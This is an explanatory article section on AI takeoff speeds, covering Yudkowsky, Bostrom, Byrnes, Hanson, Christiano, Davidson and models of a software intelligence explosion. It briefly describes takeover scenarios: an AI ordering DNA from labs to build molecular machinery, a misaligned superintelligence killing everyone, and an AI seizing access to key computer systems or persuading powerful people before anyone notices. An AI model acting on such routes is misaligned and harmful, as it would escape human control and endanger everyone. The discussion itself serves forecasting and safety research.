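Rapid improvement alone would not put one project far ahead. Yudkowsky lists three conditions that would favour such a lead: few leading projects, secret research, and designs so different that no project can easily use another's improvements. A one-week lead could then become decisive if the leader's abilities rose sharply during that week.

He relies mostly on the size of the returns. If some trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. He presents this as an extreme case, not a forecast. He also grants that Hanson had a point about sharing, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by borrowing from one another. Today's leading AI companies use broadly similar neural networks, which makes borrowing easier than he assumes in his list, although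 they keep much of their research secret.

In Yudkowsky's story of how such an AI would gain physical power, it learns to predict the shapes of proteins, then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a specialized system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem, and no takeoff followed. Designing working molecular machines is harder, so this result does not refute the story, but he had treated prediction as a problem that an AI would solve partway through its takeoff.

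### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the argument into a general form, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The table shows how long each doubling of ability takes under three assumptions, for a hypothetical system that starts with an ability of 1 and a growth rate of one unit a year.

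| Ability rises from | Fixed human effort, constant recalcitrance | Effort equals the system's ability, constant recalcitrance | Effort equals the system's ability, recalcitrance rises with its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 year | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 to 4 | 2 years | 8 months | 6 years |
| 4 to 8 | 4 years | 8 months | 24 years |

If the system does the work of improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises steeply, the system keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last, so self-improvement doesn't guarantee acceleration.

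Exponential growth need not be fast either. In the middle case, a thousandfold gain takes almost seven years. If the system had started out improving ten times as fast, the same gain would take about eight months. The formula needs a starting rate and a guess about recalcitrance, and there is no agreed unit for measuring either.

Bostrom's three speed classes, which run from minutes to centuries, differ in how much people could do during the transition. A slow takeoff would give governments time to create new institutions. A moderate one would leave time to react but probably not to build much. In a fast takeoff, people would have to depend on what they had already prepared.

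Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff but thinks it unlikely, partly because he expects optimization power to surge. A project would attract money and talent once it looked promising, and after the crossover the system would add its own growing effort. He also thinks recalcitrance could be low near the human level. There might be unused hardware, and a machine that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people have written. Following Yudkowsky, he argues that the distance between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI could cross it quickly.

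The surplus of unread writing has probably shrunk a great deal, because companies trained their language models on much of the public internet while those models were still well below human ability in many areas. The argument about optimization power does not depend on that surplus, but it requires the system's contribution to grow faster than the problems get harder.

### A jump without self-improvement

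In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that can. He expects the jump to come from that algorithm.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar design, and the instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet this one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found.

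He guesses that once such an algorithm did anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent. This might take up to two years or happen within a single training run. By his estimate, AI does millions of person-years of research over the same stretch in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that builds on LLMs. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. He guesses, with little confidence, that all this will happen 5 to 25 years from now.

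In terms of Bostrom's formula, people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think recalcitrance is high but optimization power will rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so the takeoff could be sudden even if AI contributed nothing to the research. He thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on self-improvement, because an AI good enough to transform AI research would already be extremely capable at everything else, and the critical part of the takeoff would be over.

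Byrnes also argues that progress wouldn't pause at the human level. LLMs learn mostly by imitating human writing, which gives them useful abilities quickly but makes it harder to go beyond what people know. He compares his hypothetical algorithm to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human took little more. The comparison is weaker outside games, because AlphaZero could play huge numbers of games with a clear winner, while a task like founding a company can't be repeated millions of times to see what works.

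### Many small improvements or one missing idea

The main objection to all these versions is that AI has not advanced through single great discoveries. LLMs improved because companies used much more data and computing power and made a long series of changes to their methods. If this continues, no project is likely to find one idea that puts it far ahead. Byrnes presents Christiano's version of the objection, in which developers would use advantages such as speed, size and copying to make up for AI's weaknesses before it reached the human level, so these advantages would not all arrive at once afterwards.

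Yudkowsky replies that the record shows only what unchanging human brains can do. In 2008, computing power was doubling every couple of years or less with people doing the research, and he thought it would be very odd if the trend stayed the same once the improving computers did the research instead. This is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but it doesn't establish how sharply the trend would change. His expectations about what would drive progress have also fared poorly. In 2013, he thought it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by charting the growth of computing power, but more of it has since contributed a great deal to LLMs.

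Byrnes answers that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new algorithm below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though it could already do impressive things. He cannot think what that bottleneck would be. If researchers did get stuck, some 100,000 neuroscience papers could help them copy the brain's remaining tricks. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the story of LLMs improving through a long series of small steps is partly misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the progress was gradual because LLMs depend on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system would not.

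He admits that extremely profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years earlier. The exceptions he lists include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. LLMs may help researchers search for the new algorithm, but he expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

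The history of LLMs cannot refute a prediction about an algorithm that nobody has invented. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that engineers could get from a first impressive version to superintelligence in 30 person-years. Decades of failed attempts to explain the cortex suggest that the algorithm may have many parts left to discover.

### Does the danger depend on the speed?

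Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that developers cannot reliably choose a trained AI's goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Neither claim requires a sudden jump, because a machine that took twenty years to become superintelligent could have the wrong goals as easily as one that took a week.

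They also argue that people will get only one real chance. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, so they cannot be sure how it will behave once it is strong enough. This would also be true in a slow takeoff.

Speed does affect how likely people are to fail. After a sudden jump, the first dangerous AI might have little in common with any system researchers had tested. In a gradual takeoff, each system would be only a little stronger than the last, so people would have more chances to find and correct mistakes. The book's conclusion could therefore still hold in a slow takeoff, but its near-certainty of disaster would be harder to justify.

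## The case for acceleration across the whole economy

One AI system could jump ahead only if somebody made a discovery large enough to outweigh everything the rest of the world is doing. Robin Hanson thinks this is very unlikely, because most progress in economic history has come from huge numbers of small improvements by different people. He still expects growth to become far faster than it is today. Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson also expect a rapid acceleration spread across many companies. Christiano bases this on how people develop technologies, and Davidson on a model he built of investment and AI research.

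### Three eras of growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson divided the last two million years into eras of foraging, farming and industry. He argued that the world economy grew at a roughly constant exponential rate in each era, and that the transitions between eras were comparatively short. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

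Hanson joined the eras with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the size of the old economy, y is the size of the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new one takes over. If a is 1, the two sizes add up, and a larger a means a more abrupt change. The best-fitting value of a for the transition to farming was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. For the transition to industry it was 0.094, which means a very gradual change, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

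Hanson revised the paper in 2000 and wrote a simpler account, *Economics Of The Singularity*, for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2008. His figures for industry differ greatly between the two.

| Era | Doubling time, 2000 paper | Speed-up on what came before | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up on what came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 150-fold | About 250,000 years | Not given |
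| Farming | 909 years | About 240-fold | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 150-fold | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

The world economy doubles about every 15 years. The paper's 6.3 years is an estimate of the doubling time once the industrial mode had completely taken over, and in Hanson's model that mode did not overtake the old one until 2020.

He then supposed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about as much as each earlier mode was faster than its predecessor. Applying the paper's three speed-ups to 6.3 years gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His 2008 article gave a range of a week to a month. The article's own figures would give a range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60), so he seems to have used the paper's model instead.

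### How much weight the record can bear

Hanson's three modes of economic growth give only two transitions, so he got a third speed-up by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Hanson added exponential curves together, he needed four, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. This version fit the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years. Other researchers have fitted much the same history with a single accelerating curve, which has no separate modes to count.

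The data are thin as well. Hanson took most of his output figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), DeLong explains that he combined population estimates with largely Malthusian estimates of income, which assume that population growth kept most people near subsistence. So for most of the period, the output figures are little more than population figures. Around 5000 BC, close to when farming takes over in Hanson's model, one population estimate differs from the others by a factor of about eight. Hanson substituted two newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, so the whole foraging era rests on very few numbers. The overall conclusions of AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, however, did not seem sensitive to the earliest estimates.

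The method is an even weaker guide to timing. By Hanson's count in 2008, the economy had doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times under industry. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, a new one is already overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times, and using that number instead puts the next mode at around 2075.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data from before 1900. The sum of four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time was much better, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3 when fitted to the full data. But industry was already growing by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted a new mode before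 it began. Someone who applied Hanson's method at the end of the farming era would have predicted an industrial doubling time of about four to six years. That is about three times too fast for today's economy, though a better forecast than assuming farming-era growth would continue.

The record is good evidence that growth rates can rise enormously and stay high, but weak evidence about whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or several years. Hanson himself wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore them.

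### Why machine labour might do it

Hanson's account of what could start a new mode depends on labour costs. Improving one industry does little for the whole economy, because each industry, such as farming, mining or energy, is a small part of it. Labour makes up a much larger share, with about two-thirds of all income in rich countries going directly to wages.

Hanson pictures human jobs as land and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. At first, machines take over a few tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. Cheap cars, for example, put saddle makers out of business but raised the pay of car designers. If the sea then reaches a wide, flat plain, a small further rise covers a huge number of jobs at once. He expected this to happen through *whole brain emulation*, scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a copy on a computer. Emulations would have roughly the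 same strengths and weaknesses as people, so they would become competitive at most jobs at about the same time.

He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make new machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise people. Computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a machine worker would fall at that faster rate. And as more of the economy came to run on computers, people would put more effort into improving them.

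This mechanism differs from Good's intelligence explosion because it doesn't require machines to become more intelligent than people or to redesign themselves. It would also work with AI that is nothing like an emulation, as long as the AI could do most mental work cheaply. But AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others would take over mental work unevenly, and the acceleration would probably be more gradual than Hanson describes.

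### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood much of the future of computing years before anyone else, but their tools never made them radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders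 and users.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare the computer mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's inventions helped his team a little, but the people using them still had the same brains. Hanson accepted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be new. In a 2013 post he added that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth rates had risen suddenly and stayed high only three times.

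This reflected a deeper disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the particular knowledge and skills it contains. If content matters most, AI companies will tend to advance together, because they can buy, copy and share it. If architecture matters most, one team might find a design that puts it far ahead of everyone else. Hanson imagined a team making twenty deep discoveries in a row, each doubling its system's power. That would multiply the system's power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to outweigh the rest of the world. The world has more than eight billion people, so an AI that started below the level of one person would need to improve by a factor of more than eight billion to do so.

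### Would one project outgrow the world?

Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". He objected to Yudkowsky's idea that one small project would grow so much faster than everyone else. He could hardly object to the speed itself, because he had already predicted that the world economy might double in weeks.

If the world economy doubles every month, a project that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and grows at the same rate still has a millionth a year later. But if the project doubles every week, its wealth matches the rest of the world's in about six months. A takeover of this kind requires a large and lasting gap between the two growth rates, however fast the world economy grows.

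Hanson thought such gaps were shrinking over time. The first modern humans displaced their rivals almost completely. By his account, farming spread about half by farmers taking over territory and half by neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Northern Europe industrialized first and gained much power, but its regions depended on one another and other countries could copy it. He attributed the trend mainly to information becoming harder to contain, and expected the trend to continue with AI.

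Although Yudkowsky talked of days and weeks, he wrote that an explosion lasting two years would still support his main argument. Hanson replied that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy is therefore important to his case, because the longer a takeoff lasts, the more a project's lead depends on staying hidden.

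In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) records that the motion was about who would benefit from an intelligence explosion, rather than its speed. They debated whether the first movers would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

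Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", and guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build it. He again used chimpanzees to argue that a small difference in brain design can matter enormously. Hanson answered that people pulled ahead by passing on what they learned, which language made much easier. He argued that culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough support for it, so people did not need a much better brain design to pull ahead. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because a vast number of people there do particular things, and said that few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert.

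Near the end of the debate, Hanson agreed that growth might become very fast on a world scale and said, "The issue is, how local will it be?" Support for the motion fell from 45 votes to 32 and opposition fell from 40 to 33, while the number of undecided people rose by about 20. Hanson had technically won, but he said this probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

Large language models have since given some support to both men's views. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, and several companies have built comparable ones. But their learning method is fairly simple and general. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of common-sense facts mostly by hand, and that approach did not lead to general intelligence.

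### Christiano's argument from worse versions

The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the 2008 debate as the prelude to a later one between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defended a gradual takeoff without relying on Hanson's growth modes or Hanson's belief that intelligence has a great many parts. He thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but his argument was about what would happen just before it.

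For almost any technology, it is easier to make a slightly worse version than to make the thing itself. The worse version might cost more, run more slowly, make more mistakes or handle fewer tasks. If many groups are competing and the worse version is still valuable, somebody will build it first. An AI that could do all of an engineer's work for $10 an hour would probably follow one that did most of it for $50.

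Christiano then argues that AI slightly worse than an "incredibly intelligent" system would also transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He expected AI that could raise growth to around 50% a year to arrive before AI that could double output in a year, probably by years rather than months. This reasoning underlies his test, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

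Open Philanthropy has used a definition of "transformative" AI that involves economic growth of 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Growth during the four-year doubling would be close to that, so Christiano's slow takeoff would begin with roughly the change that other forecasters consider most important.

His best counterexample is the nuclear bomb, which was vastly more powerful than earlier bombs. He thinks physics explains the exception. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could work up to a nuclear bomb through intermediate designs. Anyone who predicts a jump in AI therefore needs a similar reason why intermediate systems would be impossible or useless.

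AI Impacts has also checked whether world output passed a version of Christiano's test on longer timescales. The possible exceptions fall between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading. Population estimates for those millennia are so uncertain that the precedent is hard to rely on, but a sharp break would also be least surprising in this period on Hanson's account.

### Chimpanzees and missing ingredients

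Much of *Takeoff speeds* responds to arguments for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano takes Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans most seriously, because if a similarly modest change could improve AI as much, there might be no useful intermediate stage.

He replies that evolution favours whatever helps an individual leave descendants in its present surroundings, so it did not select chimpanzees for technological skills that would be useful many generations later. An individual also gains little from passing on knowledge that mostly benefits the group. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science, but there was little selection pressure for them. AI companies look directly for useful systems, so they should find such changes earlier and in weaker forms.

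A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes must have existed, since humans did evolve. It says the important question is whether AI developers would overlook equally simple changes. Christiano's answer is strongest for abilities that customers already want, and weaker for those that nobody has thought to measure or that become valuable only when combined with several others. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critiques his reply at greater length, but it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It also points out that Christiano's "continuous" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

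Another argument for a jump is that AI may lack a key ingredient, and that finding it would suddenly make everything else possible. Christiano knew of no really good historical examples. People have usually discovered such insights long before they needed them, or found a weak version and spent years improving it. He wanted examples from problems that many people were already trying to solve, because a breakthrough in a neglected field is much less surprising.

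Some readers suggested algorithms as examples of sudden progress, since a new method can make a calculation hundreds of times faster. Christiano replied that he knew of no case with a large economic effect, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects would be such a case, but nobody has found it yet.

Christiano answers the argument from self-improvement in the same way. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, others will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up research somewhat. Similarly, he argues that even if powerful AI spreads through the economy quickly while current AI spreads slowly, there should be systems in between. This last reply is less secure, because if AI goes from useful to superintelligent in two years, output may never have time to double over four years, even though every intermediate stage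 existed.

In his essay, he argued that the gradual outcome was more likely, but he gave about a 30% probability to a jump, in which output would double in one year without a complete four-year doubling first.

### Davidson's model, step by step

Christiano gave no detailed account of how long each stage would last. Davidson's 2023 model is an attempt to calculate those lengths from the inputs to AI development.

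The model starts with *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. For the largest training run, the amount of computing power is the money spent on computing multiplied by the amount each dollar buys.

Davidson then links effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. A larger training run produces an AI that can do more of these tasks. His central guess was that going from 20% of tasks to 100% would take roughly 10,000 times as much effective compute.

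Suppose that each year spending rises 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows sevenfold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes a little under five years.

The next step allows AI to speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of making a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and AGI could do all of it. If people's time is the only limit and they concentrate on the remaining tasks, automating a share p of the work multiplies its speed by 1/(1 − p). Automating 20% of the work makes it 1.25 times as fast, 50% twice as fast, and 90% ten times as fast. Davidson's equations are more complicated because research also needs equipment and computing power, which limit the gain.

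Useful AI also attracts investment. Companies spend more on training, chip makers build more factories, and some of the extra output pays for research into better chips and algorithms. In the illustration, if AI doubled the pace of progress in chips and algorithms, effective compute would grow almost 20-fold a year, and the same 10,000-fold increase would take about three years.

Davidson's median estimate for the time from 20% to full automation was also three years. That time depends strongly on how large an increase is required. At the faster growth rate in the illustration, a 100-fold increase would take about a year and a half, and a 100-million-fold increase about six years.

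The result dates from 2023, when Davidson had to estimate the requirements for AGI from the brain and from AI systems much weaker than today's. He also assumed that enough effective compute would produce AGI. That assumption rules out a missing ingredient, so a smooth path in the model's results is not evidence against one. The percentages describe the work AI could readily automate, which may be much more than companies actually give it.

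### What a gradual start does not rule out

A takeoff that begins gradually could still become extremely fast. Hanson's paper gives an example in which a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth that year is 6% higher than its previous rate, which at present would mean a rise from about 4.7% to 5% a year. People could easily mistake such a small rise for an ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

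Faster growth also makes a short lead more valuable. If two companies are on the same path three months apart and their AI doubles in power every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as powerful. Many groups could therefore start close together and become very unequal without any of them making an unexpected discovery.

A jump could also come after widely used AI has doubled output over four years, if a company then found the algorithm that Byrnes expects. This would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since the test concerns only which doubling comes first.

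A gradual start also does not guarantee that economic growth will provide a warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could bring about a point of no return before world output accelerates. For example, an AI might gain access to important computer systems or persuade powerful people while it still contributed little to measured output. Christiano expects AI's power to be visible in the economy, but this requires people to use AI widely before it can do irreversible harm.

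## The case for a rapid feedback loop in AI research

Since 2025, the debate has centred on whether a rapid feedback loop in AI research could make AI superintelligent before the wider economy changes much. In this scenario, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, as gradualists expect, until AI can do the work of AI researchers. Progress then becomes very fast inside a few companies, as those who predict a jump expect.

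Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that much of the automation of AI research could happen out of public view, because a company might use its newest systems itself before selling them. They think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place in companies that have plenty of data on how it is done.

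The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly came to a similar view. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he wrote that an AI might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though perhaps not at the level of the best systems.

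Other researchers are more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two people who disagree about the loop. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind described it as about ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed amount of computing power. He gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and said that Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%.

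### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers, and some of them find a way to get the same results with half the computing power. The company can now run 200,000 researchers on the same chips, or use the freed computing power to make the existing ones faster or more capable. This stronger workforce will find the next improvement sooner than the last one, unless the next one is harder by enough to cancel out the extra research.

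"Software" here includes training data and working methods as well as algorithms and code. A company can use better software almost immediately, but new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do AI research at expert level, a single leading company's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if each copy cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of people for this work.

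*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) separates two possible effects of automating AI research. The first is a one-time speedup from the sudden growth in the research workforce. The second is continued acceleration, which depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. A company could get the first effect without the second, in which case progress would jump to a higher speed and then gradually slow down. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and might fit ten.

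### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also improve chips or build more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Its odds are rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might slow progress.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
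|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips or make chip-making equipment | Many months to adapt factories and print enough new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

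Chip production is the slowest feedback loop, but the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so production needs only small improvements in technology to speed up. Software progress is less certain to accelerate because researchers have to keep finding new ideas.

If software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. If AI also has to design better chips, Davidson and colleagues call it an *AI-technology* explosion, and if it has to build more chips as well, a *full-stack* explosion. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% with software alone, 75% with software and chip design, and 90% with all three.

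They describe three scenarios. In the gradual one, software and chip design are too weak to cause acceleration, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before robots that build factories eventually make it extremely fast. In the bumpy one, a software explosion improves efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows down, after which further acceleration depends on hardware. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress has noticeably slowed.

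Only the last of these fits the usual picture of a takeoff inside a few laboratories. In the other two, significantly superhuman AI comes after long delays and a large industrial expansion, much as Hanson or Christiano might expect. The third position in the debate can therefore become the second if software improvements reach their limit early. The type of explosion would also affect who gets ahead, because a single company might control a software explosion, but a full-stack one would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries.

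Davidson and colleagues think Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which would last minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. Even with very aggressive assumptions, Davidson's earlier model produced a takeoff lasting months. But they think progress could eventually become about 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective compute doubling every day or so. They argue that hardware might keep up because fruit fly populations, brains included, can double in days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, so flexible chips might take longer to make.

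### When the loop speeds up

The condition for acceleration comes from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

**dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)**

For AI research, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe why research gets less rewarding:

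- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after efficiency doubles, the same researchers improve it at only about 71% of their previous percentage rate.

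Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the number of chips and on how efficiently the software uses them. If C is the computing power available, L equals C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

**dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)**

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The power of A in the last equation, 1 + λ − β, is the *growth exponent*, p, and it is above 1 in exactly the same cases. (Ord calls this exponent r, so his r and the ratio are different numbers.)

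*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, explains that if research effort grows steadily, the ratio r is how fast efficiency grows relative to effort. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so the same chips can run an AI workforce four times as large, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows to only about 1.4 times its size, and the loop gradually weakens.

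Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and β is 0.5. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take.

| λ | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |

In the first row, doubling the workforce makes research about 1.52 times as fast, but harder problems reduce that speed to 71% of what it would otherwise be. The net gain is about 7%, so the second doubling takes 5.6 months. Progress accelerates throughout, yet the thousandfold improvement takes almost four years. After three doublings, the accelerating case is only about a month ahead of the steady one, which would be hard to detect in real data.

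Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, but it does not necessarily jump suddenly. The starting speed also matters, as in Bostrom's formula. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the scenario in the first row would take seven and a half months. This is why the one-off growth in the workforce is so important to the case for a fast takeoff.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at recent central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else held research back, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. With the starting speed and β used in the table, the same increase would take about 20 months if r were 1.9, but almost seven years if it were 1.2. So even a reliable estimate of r would leave the length of the takeoff very uncertain.

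No one has a reliable estimate of r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same condition and treats hyperbolic growth in software as plausible but unproven. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple equation overstates the case if experiments need a lot of computing power. The value of r would also change over time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that returns fall and progress slows as software approaches the limits of efficiency.

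In this equation, the AI researchers become more efficient to run but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and thinks it underestimates what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But that assumes AI can already do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers the case where some tasks still need people. In that case, running more copies of the AI helps less and less unless the AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks. Whether there is an explosion depends on whichever improves too slowly, efficiency or capability.

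### How "AI 2027" turns years into months

The best-known story about this loop is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long each later step would take if the computing power used for training did not increase.

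| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story's "race" ending | Median forecast | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, or none if the coder is already a superhuman researcher |
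| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The best AI researcher's whole job, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any person | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

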